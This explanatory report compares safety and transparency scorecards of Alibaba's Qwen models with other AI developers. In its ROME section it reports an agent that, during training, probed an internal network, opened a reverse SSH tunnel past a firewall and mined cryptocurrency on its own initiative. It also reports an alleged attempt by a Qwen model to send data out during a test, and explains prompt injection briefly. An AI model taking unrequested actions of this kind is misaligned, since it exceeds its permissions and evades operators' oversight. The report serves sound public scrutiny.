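The companies with the best grades did not do much better than Alibaba. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D. The reviewers found that even these three had "no explicit safety strategy". They scored higher because they had done more relevant research and given more support to outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risks "sensible but entirely inadequate".

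Some reviewers also doubted that the leaders' research would work. For example, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might one day reveal that a model is planning to deceive people, but one reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention". Knowing that a system is dangerous helps only if someone can still stop it.

No company has solved the problem, so Alibaba's F does not put it far behind a group that has. Companies in quite different positions also received an F, including Meta, although the Future of Life Institute listed Meta's provisions on loss of control among the industry's constructive attempts.

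Alibaba's silence reveals more on some indicators than on others. The strategy indicator counts only published plans. As with safety frameworks, this is defensible, because outsiders cannot judge whether a secret plan is credible. In December the Institute said companies could instead state clearly that they do not intend to build such systems, which a company that really had no such ambitions could do in a paragraph.

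Internal monitoring is the hardest to judge from outside. Anthropic reports that it monitors how its models behave when staff use them, and that it has improved the monitoring system's ability to catch problems. Alibaba could have a similar system without outsiders knowing. In its summary, the Institute gave Z.ai, which did answer the survey, some credit for reducing threats from internal use, but still gave it an F for the domain.

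Research is different because it is supposed to be public. An unpublished discovery might make a company's own models safer, but it would not help anyone else, so a company that publishes no papers is contributing little to the field. The main difficulty is compiling a complete list of papers. The Future of Life Institute starts with a list kept by AI Lab Watch, then adds newer work and research from companies that AI Lab Watch does not cover. Staff could still overlook a relevant paper, particularly if its authors do not describe it as safety research.

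Alibaba's strongest case for credit is its support for outside researchers. The indicator counts access to models, and Alibaba lets anyone download many of its Qwen models. Researchers can examine how those models work internally, retrain them and repeat each other's experiments more freely than they could with a model available only through a company's service. This helps researchers even if Alibaba releases the models mainly for commercial reasons. But the same access lets people remove the safeguards, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about how much credit it deserves. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether any reviewer gave Alibaba credit for it.

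## Alibaba's grades for governance and transparency

In July 2026, the AI Safety Index gave Alibaba a D- for governance and accountability and a D for information sharing, both down from a D+ in December. The reviewers had slightly more material on these topics than on risk assessment, including a code of ethics and reports of a 2021 scandal. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers some of the same questions, so readers can compare the two teams' findings.

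### Governance mostly means whistleblowing

The name of the domain suggests a broad review of how a company makes decisions, but three of its four indicators are about whistleblowing:

- **Company structure:** Does the company's legal form allow or require it to put safety ahead of profit?
- **Whistleblowing policy transparency:** Can outsiders read the rules for employees who report a problem?
- **Whistleblowing policy quality:** How well do those rules match international standards, and do they cover AI safety?
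- **Reporting culture and track record:** What has happened to employees who spoke up?

The Future of Life Institute devotes so much space to whistleblowing because employees may be the first to notice that a model is behaving dangerously or that managers are ignoring a risk.

Alibaba's structure is listed as "For-profit company", essentially the same entry as Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. This puts it behind Anthropic and OpenAI. A trust of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a growing share of its board, and eventually a majority, while a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. Such arrangements don't always last. xAI became a benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose, in April 2023 and dropped that status in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, it was still claiming the status in court a year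 later.

The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at Alibaba. It did find Alibaba Group's code of ethics, in which the company tells employees to report violations of the law, the code or company policies to a compliance officer and promises they will not suffer retaliation. The code also refers to separate whistleblower rules, but the Institute found no public copy. The Institute links to a version of the code that Alibaba filed with the US securities regulator in 2014, years before the first Qwen model, and Alibaba may have updated it since.

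For the third indicator, the Institute's staff do the scoring themselves, which is unusual for the Index. They give each company 0 to 10 on 29 criteria and average the results:

| Company | Whistleblowing policy score (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 |
| Meta | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 |
| Mistral | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 |

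Alibaba's best result was a 7 for the range of problems that employees can report. It got a 2 on five other criteria, including who the policy covers and whether it bans retaliation, and a 0 on the remaining 23. The criteria with a 0 include anonymous reporting, confidentiality and all four AI-specific criteria.

A 0 can mean that the staff had no information. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy either, but it scored 5.6 because Google described its policy in the Institute's survey. Alibaba's internal rules could be equally good, but it chose not to answer the survey's 16 questions about them.

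The AI-specific criteria show a gap, though. One of them is whether a company protects employees who report violations of its safety framework. Alibaba has no published framework, and its code covers only violations of laws, the code itself and company policies. An engineer who thought a new Qwen model was too dangerous to release might not be able to name any rule that the release would break.

### The 2021 whistleblower case

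The evidence on Alibaba's track record is a single case. In August 2021, an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company had ignored her internal complaints. Her post spread on Alibaba's intranet and Chinese social media, and Alibaba fired the manager. Daniel Zhang, then chief executive, called the incident "shameful" and promised zero tolerance for harassment.

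In November 2021 Alibaba fired the woman too, saying that she had spread false information and damaged the company's reputation. It also fired ten other employees who had publicised the case internally. The following month, a vice president who had resigned over the scandal sued the woman for defamation and denied ignoring her complaint. The Institute's entry includes Alibaba's reasons and the vice president's denial, but no independent finding on whether the woman's dismissal was retaliation. The reviewers treated it as retaliation, and firing ten people for publicising the case does seem inconsistent with the promise in the code of ethics.

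The case had nothing to do with AI. It happened before Alibaba released any Qwen model, under a different chief executive, and more than four years before the Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. The Institute advises giving evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older cases.

The Alibaba case is still somewhat relevant to AI safety, because an engineer deciding whether to go public about a dangerous model would want to know what happened to the last person who embarrassed the company, whatever the subject. The Future of Life Institute also counts cases unrelated to AI against other companies. Google DeepMind's entry, for example, includes a Google sales employee who said she had suffered retaliation for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct, although a judge later dismissed her claims. The Alibaba case is weak evidence about the company's culture today, but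 it isn't evidence that Alibaba has punished anyone for raising a concern about AI.

A lack of reported retaliation is also hard to interpret. The Institute found no reports of it at DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, but these companies are much smaller than Alibaba, so fewer of their disputes are likely to reach the press. All three got an F for governance. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at these companies, while others noted the lack of incidents. Alibaba's written code probably helped it get a slightly better grade despite the scandal.

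The scandal cannot explain why Alibaba's grade fell, because the December evidence already included it. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Alibaba a D+ for governance, the fourth-best grade of the eight companies. DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai each got a D, and by July all three had an F. The reviewers may have become stricter with companies that publish little about governance.

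The Institute appears to have made a copying error in its advice to Alibaba. It mentions the lack of a whistleblowing channel, "even absent reported incidents", in the same words it uses for DeepSeek and Z.ai. The wording fits those two companies, but Alibaba's own entry lists both a channel (the compliance officer) and an incident. The main recommendation, to publish a whistleblowing policy, still makes sense.

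### Information sharing: ten indicators

The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found for Alibaba on each indicator of information sharing, with some companies that did more.

| Indicator | Alibaba | Companies that did more |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | None published | Anthropic and xAI publish theirs |
| Behaviour specification | No detailed specification | Anthropic and OpenAI publish one |
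| G7 reporting on AI safety practices | No submission | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI submitted reports |
| EU code of practice | No public stance | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI signed, and xAI signed the safety chapter |
| Seoul safety commitments | Not signed | All the others except DeepSeek signed |
| The Institute's survey | No response | Five companies responded |
| Statement against developing superintelligence | No signatures | Z.ai's chief executive signed |
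| Serious incident reporting | Only duties under Chinese law | Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse |
| Openness about extreme risks | Company and leaders "rarely engage with the subject publicly" | Anthropic's leaders discuss them often |
| Engagement with AI safety regulation | Helped draft a national labelling standard | Anthropic endorsed safety bills in California and Illinois |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives its model before the user types anything. Changing it can change the model's behaviour immediately. In 2025, xAI blamed unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt for two episodes, one involving political censorship and the other racially charged statements. It then began publishing its prompts, which lets outsiders look for such changes. Most companies, including Alibaba, keep theirs private. This secrecy affects only people who use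 Qwen through a company's service, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can write their own prompt.

A behaviour specification describes how the developer wants the model to behave, including what it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's runs to about 28,000 words. Anthropic's ranks Claude's priorities as safety, then ethics, then the company's guidelines, then helpfulness. Users can check such a document to see whether a strange answer is a fault or intended. Qwen users have nothing comparable. This matters for downloaded models too, because the developer has already trained in much of their behaviour.

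The next five indicators cover whether a company joined, signed or answered something, and Alibaba did none of the five. However, three of them concern schemes set up by foreign governments, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Alibaba is not based in a G7 country.

On incident reporting, the Institute describes Chinese law rather than Alibaba's practices. The rules require AI providers to remove illegal content, adjust their models where necessary, and report the incident to the authorities. The entries for DeepSeek and Z.ai are identical to Alibaba's. Alibaba's entry doesn't show whether the company has ever reported an incident or what it would do if a model helped someone plan a serious attack. The Institute notes that the rules don't directly address catastrophic risks. A report to a regulator may also never become public.

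OpenAI regularly publishes accounts of how people have tried to misuse its models and how it responded, but it told the Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body. Qwen customers, by contrast, have a law to rely on but little public information about incidents.

Alibaba's silence on extreme risks is better than the response from Mistral, whose chief executive has called warnings about them "distraction tactics". But silence from a leading developer leaves the public less informed, because its staff know more than outsiders about what its newest models can do.

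Only the entry on regulation credits Alibaba with doing something. The company helped draft a binding national standard for labelling AI-generated content, both visibly and in ways that software can detect. The standard should make fakes easier to spot, but it has little to do with weapons or loss of control. The Institute's evidence includes lobbying against safety rules by several American companies, but none by Alibaba.

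The grading scale describes a D as "Rarely discloses meaningful information; limited or inconsistent cooperation", together with messages that play down risks or discourage oversight. Most of that fits Alibaba, but the part about messages fits less well because Alibaba has mostly said nothing. The fall from a D+ may not mean much. If the Institute rounds letters down, as its published scores suggest, the underlying score could have dropped by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.7 points. Six of the eight companies graded in both editions got a lower grade for information sharing in July, and the Institute gives no specific reason for Alibaba's lower grade.

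### Stanford's index: 26 points out of 100

Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, each a question about what the developer discloses. It has no panel or letter grades. The researchers award one point if the disclosure meets a written standard and zero if it doesn't. For each indicator, they publish the evidence they found, the reason for the score and an example of an answer that would earn the point.

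Alibaba's points in the Stanford CRFM report add up to 26, well below the average of 40. At least seven of the 13 companies scored higher than Alibaba, and at least three scored lower. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranks IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last. Stanford HAI gives 31 for Meta and 18 for Mistral. Meta came last and OpenAI second to last among the six companies that Stanford has scored in every edition, which include Anthropic, so OpenAI and Anthropic also finished ahead of Alibaba. DeepSeek was in the bottom half, like Alibaba.

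According to Stanford CRFM, Alibaba was one of six companies that did not submit a report on themselves, while IBM, Meta and OpenAI were among the seven that did. Submitting a report can help because, on more than a dozen indicators, a developer can earn the point by disclosing that it does not do something. For example, it can earn the whistleblowing point by disclosing that it has no whistleblower policy. Because the index measures disclosure, a high score does not guarantee good safety practices. Anthropic also did not submit a report but still scored higher than OpenAI, so the lack of a report does not fully explain Alibaba's low score.

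Grouping the indicators by subject shows what Alibaba is willing to publish:

| Subject | Alibaba's points | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | 20 |
| Computing power, training process, staff and cost | 3 | 14 |
| Model design, access and capabilities | 7 | 12 |
| Risks, safeguards and release decisions | 0 | 12 |
| Versions, distribution and terms of use | 5 | 6 |
| Who uses the model, and for what | 0 | 12 |
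| Reporting of flaws and incidents | 0 | 7 |
| Model behaviour and protections for users | 4 | 8 |
| Usage rules, oversight and commitments | 4 | 9 |
| **Total** | **26** | **100** |

Alibaba is fairly open about how Qwen 3 works and how to get it. Developers need this information before building a product with the model, so Alibaba has a commercial reason to publish it. Alibaba scored zero on the 31 indicators about risks, usage and incidents.

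The score may be too generous for Alibaba's current flagship models. Qwen 3 came out in 2025 with open weights, which earned Alibaba one point directly and a second through the published configuration file, which describes the model's design. A closed model such as Qwen 3.5 Max would lose the first point and possibly the second. Stanford does not appear to have published a newer edition by early December 2026.

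### How Stanford awards a point

Three of the researchers' decisions show how the scoring works in practice.

The first indicator covers how the developer acquired its training data. In its technical report on Qwen 3, Alibaba says that the data covered 119 languages and dialects, that one Qwen model extracted text from a large number of PDF-like documents, and that others generated textbooks, questions and answers, and code. But Stanford CRFM wants to know which of several methods the developer used, including crawling the web, licensing data and taking it from its own products. The report leaves much of that unclear, so Alibaba got a 0, the same score it would have got for publishing nothing.

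Alibaba got the point for explaining how it enforces its usage rules. The evidence is one sentence in Qwen Chat's terms of service, where Alibaba says it "may use automated detection and monitoring mechanisms" to find violations and act on them. To earn the point, a company must make a reasonable attempt to describe how it detects, reviews and responds to violations. A stricter scorer could have given a 0, since the sentence doesn't explain who reviews a violation or what happens to the user, and it doesn't commit Alibaba to monitoring anything.

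The indicator on risk evaluation is the most relevant to safety. To earn the point, a developer must list the risks it considered and publish measurements for most of them when it releases the model. The example answer reports how often attackers got a model to comply with harmful requests, such as for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The researchers checked Alibaba's technical report and its pages on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and code. They found no such measurements for Qwen 3 and gave Alibaba a 0.

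Alibaba has shown it can test a model and publish the results. It got the equivalent point for capabilities after reporting scores on a long list of tests, including mathematics problems in 55 languages. But it published nothing comparable on whether Qwen 3 would help someone do harm.

### Where the two indexes agree and differ

The scorecards agree most strongly on safety testing. Stanford's researchers found no published risk evaluation for Qwen 3 in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found none for Qwen 3.5 Max in 2026. Two teams looking at different models in different years are unlikely to have both missed published evaluations, so Alibaba probably did not publish any.

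The two teams also agree that Alibaba does not publish its system prompt, and they partly agree on its behaviour specifications. Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba a point for stating that it trains Qwen to be helpful, engaging and natural, but not the point for setting out what the model may and may not do. The Institute wanted a detailed document, so a sentence about helpfulness did not meet its standard.

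On whistleblowing, Stanford CRFM noted "No information provided about whistleblower protection policies", while the Institute found the code of ethics. Even with the code, Alibaba might not have earned the point, since Stanford also asks how the company handles reports and whether anyone outside the company oversees the process.

Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba a point for joining the CAICT commitments, the Chinese safety pledges. None of the Institute's ten information-sharing indicators covers these commitments, although its reviewers gave Alibaba some credit for them under safety frameworks.

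Much of the rest does not overlap. Stanford asks about carbon emissions from training, water use and the pay of people who label data. The Institute asks how leaders talk about catastrophic risks, what laws the company supports and how it has treated employees who complained. A company could therefore improve a lot on one index without changing its result on the other.

These differences matter less for Alibaba, which was near the bottom of both scorecards, than for some other companies. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a B for information sharing, the second-best grade. That same month, Stanford placed OpenAI second to last among the six companies it has always scored. xAI got a C from the Institute and was tied for last, or close to it, at Stanford.

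## Model tests and incidents behind Alibaba's best grade

Alibaba's best grade in the July 2026 AI Safety Index was a C- for current harms, up from a D+ in December. Z.ai got the same grade, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better.

Alibaba probably does better here because the grade depends less on what the company publishes. Four of the domain's nine indicators are collections of outside safety tests. The Future of Life Institute reports that in July the reviewers called Alibaba "stronger than expected in terms of benchmark performance". The table compares Qwen3.6-Max-Preview with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

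| Test collection | Better result | Alibaba | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Higher (maximum 1) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| AIR-Bench | Higher (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| TrustLLM | Higher (maximum 1) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Center for AI Safety tests | Lower (minimum 0) | 56.32 | 34.80 | 42.30 |

Meta's model had no results on any of these, so the comparisons below cover eight companies.

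### Refusing harmful requests

HELM Safety, from Stanford, averages five tests:

- **HarmBench** measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
- **SimpleSafetyTests** consists of plainly dangerous requests.
- **AnthropicRedTeam** uses hostile prompts that people wrote to provoke bad answers.
- **BBQ** checks for social bias.
- **XSTest** checks whether a model can refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

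Qwen's average of 0.98 was the highest of the eight, but it was practically tied with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind and xAI both scored 0.87, Z.ai 0.81, DeepSeek 0.80 and Mistral 0.67.

AIR-Bench has 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies. The score is the share of requests that the model properly refuses. Qwen did best on legal and rights-related risks such as defamation (0.94) and worst on a group that includes cyberattacks (0.78).

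AIR-Bench contains no harmless requests, so it cannot measure whether a model refuses too much. Z.ai's model had the highest AIR-Bench score, 0.94, but the lowest XSTest score, 0.46, so it probably refuses many harmless requests too. Qwen had the highest XSTest score, 0.97, and seems fairly good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least when the harm is easy to recognise.

In the Future of Life Institute's earlier AIR-Bench table, from November 2025, Alibaba scored 0.79. That score was for a different kind of model, a compressed version of the open-weight Qwen3 235B, so the rise to 0.86 does not show that one product became safer. Several competitors gained much more with their newer models. DeepSeek rose from 0.48 to 0.78, xAI from 0.40 to 0.77 and Z.ai from 0.55 to 0.94. In November Alibaba was well ahead of the other two Chinese companies, but by May Z.ai had overtaken it.

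TrustLLM is a broader test that averages scores for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, using more than 30 datasets. Alibaba came second to Anthropic, whose lead came entirely from ethics (0.89 to Alibaba's 0.74). But second place doesn't mean much, because seven of the eight companies had averages between 0.57 and 0.62.

### A missing test in the Center for AI Safety's average

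Alibaba did worse on the six tests from the Center for AI Safety, which cover honesty, overconfidence and harmful behaviour as well as refusals. Lower scores are better on all six.

| Test | What it measures | Alibaba | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | How easily attackers can turn an AI agent against its instructions | No result | 44.5 | 41.5 |
| Virology refusals | Willingness to answer hazardous virology questions | 99.5 | 42.3 | 84.0 |
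| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Overconfidence on very hard academic questions | 66.3 | 28.1 | 41.9 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 38.5 | 17.1 | 9.9 |
| Machiavelli | Deception in text-based games | 60.1 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| TextQuests | Needlessly harmful acts in adventure games | 17.2 | 20.8 | 24.4 |

Alibaba's published average of 56.32 covers five tests (281.6 / 5), while the other seven companies' averages cover six. Alibaba has no result for Agent Red Teaming. Most companies did badly on that test, with an average score of 71.7, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored above 90. A result on it would probably have raised Alibaba's average.

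How much depends on what one assumes about the missing result:

- If Qwen had matched OpenAI, which did best, its average would be (281.6 + 41.5) / 6 = 53.85.
- If it had got the average of the other seven companies, its own average would be 58.88.
- If it had matched DeepSeek, its average would be 62.08.

It is also possible to compare the companies without assuming anything, by leaving Agent Red Teaming out for everyone:

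| Company | Published average | Average on the five shared tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.80 | 32.86 |
| OpenAI | 42.30 | 42.44 |
| xAI | 47.10 | 38.46 |
| Z.ai | 54.50 | 50.26 |
| Alibaba | 56.32 | 56.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 57.70 | 55.62 |
| DeepSeek | 60.20 | 54.10 |
| Mistral | 69.27 | 64.94 |

Alibaba ranks fifth of eight on the published averages but seventh on the shared tests, ahead of only Mistral. It trails Google DeepMind and DeepSeek by small margins, but the published average alone would give a reviewer too favourable an impression.

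The gap is also unfortunate because this test is about agents, which can use tools and act on a computer. One danger it covers is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. A model that refuses to write malware in a chat could still follow hidden instructions to leak a customer's files.

### Why 99.5 on virology is a bad result

Lower scores are safer on the virology test. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the test as measuring how useful a model is at answering dual-use biology questions. The Future of Life Institute instead describes it as measuring "the rate at which AIs refuse" hazardous questions, which makes 99.5 look like a near-perfect score.

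The number is most likely the percentage of questions the model did not refuse. It is unlikely to be the percentage answered correctly, because the full Virology Capabilities Test is very hard. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, while OpenAI's o3, then the best model, scored 43.8%.

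Qwen scored 0.99 on HarmBench but answered almost every virology question that experts thought it should refuse. These results are compatible because a request for help with a bomb is obviously dangerous, while a virology question may sound like a scientist asking why an experiment failed. Recognising the danger in such a question takes expertise, and the same answer could help someone develop a vaccine.

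Other developers had similar results. Google DeepMind also scored 99.5, Z.ai 98.4, and DeepSeek and Mistral 100. Only Anthropic (42.3) and xAI (43.9) scored below 50. The result doesn't show that Qwen's answers were correct or would help anyone make a weapon. Establishing that would require checking the answers or running an uplift trial. But the result does mean Qwen's excellent HELM Safety score is weak evidence about the biological risks that worry many safety researchers most.

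### The ROME incident

The domain also covers real incidents, and Alibaba's entry has one, involving an experimental agent called ROME. ROME had 30 billion parameters and used the Qwen3 architecture, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba-affiliated researchers about building agents, describes a security incident during the training of ROME. The researchers were using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. These included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

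The researchers first suspected a badly configured server or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started those actions itself.

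In the most striking case, ROME opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a tunnel is an outgoing connection that lets the computer at the other end connect back in, so it can bypass a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic. ROME also diverted processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

The researchers called the actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. That is plausible, but their account does not show what led the agent to mining in particular, how many episodes there were, or how much computing power was lost.

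The team then searched the rest of its logs for similar behaviour and built new training data. It planted hazards in ordinary tasks, for example by steering a code-editing agent towards changing protected system files. It paired these tasks with examples of safe behaviour and used them in further training. This was a sensible response, but the account of the incident includes no before-and-after test of whether it worked.

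Alibaba's firewall raised the alarm, but the training environment had already let the agent reach an outside computer, and the researchers had not been watching for this kind of behaviour.

### Why the reviewers gave credit

The researchers disclosed the incident themselves, in a few paragraphs of a long technical paper published in December 2025. Outsiders might never have known about it otherwise. News coverage followed in March, including Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The Index's reviewers said Alibaba had "properly addressed" the incident and praised its "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions.

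The credit seems fair. Punishing a company for reporting a failure like this would encourage others to keep quiet. The known damage was also limited to Alibaba's own systems and costs, while other companies' entries involve serious harm to the public. Researchers estimated that xAI's Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over users' suicides. The Institute says harms like these lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong test results.

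Part of Alibaba's entry, however, appears to belong to another company. It lists an emergency plan with a 24-hour duty roster, a practice drill in the past year, and a tested ability to return to an older version of a model within 12 hours. The cited source is question 32 of the Institute's survey, which Alibaba did not answer. The answers may be Z.ai's, since Z.ai did respond and the Institute commends its "meaningful incident-response infrastructure". If the reviewers read the same entry, some may have credited Alibaba with another company's preparations.

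In October 2026, after the Index's cut-off, Cohere, a competitor, alleged that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026). Cohere has a commercial interest in making Qwen look risky, so the claim needs independent testing. If true, it would be more worrying for customers than ROME, because it concerns what a model might do on their own machines.

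### Open weights and privacy

On the fine-tuning indicator, the Institute notes that Alibaba protects the weights of Qwen 3.5 Max but has released many smaller models, including some from the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series, with no protection against tampering. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release even the weights of their flagship models.

The July test scores are therefore a poor guide for anyone who downloads Qwen. The older AIR-Bench score of 0.79 is more relevant to them, although the model tested is now dated.

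Open weights help with privacy, since people who run Qwen on their own computers need not send their conversations to Alibaba. But Alibaba trains its models on content from users of Qwen's chat service after removing identifying details, and the Future of Life Institute found no way to opt out. All nine companies train on at least some user data by default, but Anthropic lets consumers switch this off, and OpenAI exempts business accounts. The evidence on Alibaba comes from its chat service's privacy policy, so companies that buy Qwen through Alibaba Cloud would need to check their own contracts.

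For watermarking, the Institute credits Alibaba with what Chinese law requires.

### Military use

The Institute lists one confirmed military connection for Alibaba. Alibaba co-founded a company, Qianxun SI, with the state-owned arms manufacturer Norinco in 2015, and worked with Norinco on uses of China's BeiDou satellite navigation system in 2019, both before Qwen existed.

The more serious claims come from the US government. In October 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told Congress that the Pentagon had concluded Alibaba belonged on its list of companies that aid the Chinese military. The following month, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the allegation. Alibaba called the claims "completely false" and the leak a "malicious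 PR operation" meant to undermine a trade deal between Presidents Trump and Xi.

The memo's allegation is serious, but the public has not seen the evidence for it, and nothing in the Institute's entry shows a military using Qwen. The allegation probably had little effect on the C-, because the Institute says its reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. The American companies' military work is also much better documented. OpenAI, for example, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in June 2025 that covers warfighting as well as administration.

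## Concordia AI's reviews of Chinese developers and Qwen models

Concordia AI scores models, including Qwen, on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It does not grade companies, so it has no equivalent of the D- that the Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba. It also covers AI safety in China in a newsletter and a series of reports, and at least one developer, DeepSeek, has paid it to assess a model.

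The platform is the most useful of these for judging Alibaba because Concordia can test a Qwen model even if Alibaba publishes nothing about it.

### How the platform scores a model

The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, has a risk index for each of four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each index rises with a model's capability score and falls with its safety score.

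Most of the tests are public benchmarks that other researchers built. The capability tests in the first report included these:

| Capability test | What it measures | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting flaws in software | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
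| CyBench | Solving puzzles from hacking contests | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding faults in laboratory procedures | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench-CloningScenarios | Working through DNA cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench-SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | The best model scored 71.5, against 79 for humans |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Scores rose slightly |

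The safety tests included refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and honesty:

| Safety test | What it measures | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused more than 80% of them, and 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% of models refused more than 80%, and 35% refused fewer than 20% |
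| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | 30% of models refused more than 80%, and 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50 |

The two biology tests show how much a safety score depends on the questions. On SciKnowEval, 40% of the models refused more than four in five harmful requests, but on SOSBench-Bio only 15% did. The same model could make its developer look fairly careful on SciKnowEval and careless on SOSBench-Bio.

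MASK also appears in the AI Safety Index's evidence. A high score is good on Concordia's platform but bad in the Index, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

The capability tests take few resources, so reviewers can repeat them on many models and follow a family like Qwen over time, though none of the tests is an uplift trial.

### Why a better model can get a worse score

A simplified formula shows how capability and safety interact. It is an illustration, not Concordia's own formula:

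risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

The top CyBench score rose from 25 to 40 in the year before the first report. Suppose that the two models with those scores both had a safety score of 60:

- The older model's risk is 25 × 40 / 100 = 10.
- The newer model's risk is 40 × 40 / 100 = 16.

The two models are equally good at refusing, but the newer one's risk is 60% higher because anyone who gets past its safeguards gets better help. Its developer would have to raise its safety score from 60 to 75 to bring the risk back to 10.

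Concordia found a similar pattern among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. They scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. Most of the models on what Concordia calls the Risk Pareto Frontier were also reasoning models. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe.

A single risk number works reasonably well for a model that people can use only through its developer's service, but less well for one that anyone can download. For example, a third model with a capability of 20 and a safety score of 50 has a risk of 10, the same as the newer model after its developer improved the safeguards. If someone retrains both models until they refuse nothing, their safety scores fall to 0, and the risk rises to 20 for the third model and 40 for the newer one.

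A low risk index for Qwen's open-weight models is much more reassuring if it comes from low capability than if it comes from safeguards that a user can remove.

### Qwen's results in 2025

Concordia's first report described how the risk indices of several model families had changed over the previous year:

| Model family | Developer | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Consistently low in all four areas |
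| GPT | OpenAI | Consistently low in all four areas |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Early spike, then a decline, for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Early spike, then a decline, for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Early spike, then a decline, for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Grok | xAI | Sharp increase for loss of control |
| Hunyuan | Tencent | Steep increase for biological risks |

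This is a better result for Alibaba than its grades from the Future of Life Institute would suggest. Qwen's risk was falling in three areas while the worst models were getting worse. The highest risk index that any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. (Those figures track the riskiest model so far, so they can rise or stay flat but never fall. They say little about a typical model.)

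Qwen could still have been riskier than Claude or GPT, even after a large decline. Concordia described those two families as consistently low-risk, while Qwen's risk was coming down from a spike.

The trend alone doesn't show whether the index fell because Alibaba improved Qwen's safeguards or because the later models that Concordia tested were less capable in the areas that matter. The second explanation is plausible because Alibaba releases models in many sizes, and a small model released in September can easily be weaker than a large one released in March.

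The jailbreak results suggest that Qwen's safeguards still had room to improve. Claude and GPT were the only families that consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject, so at least one Qwen model scored 80 or lower. By contrast, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored 0.99 out of 1 on HarmBench, the jailbreak test in the Index's evidence. Both results can be right because that model is newer and the two tests use different attacks.

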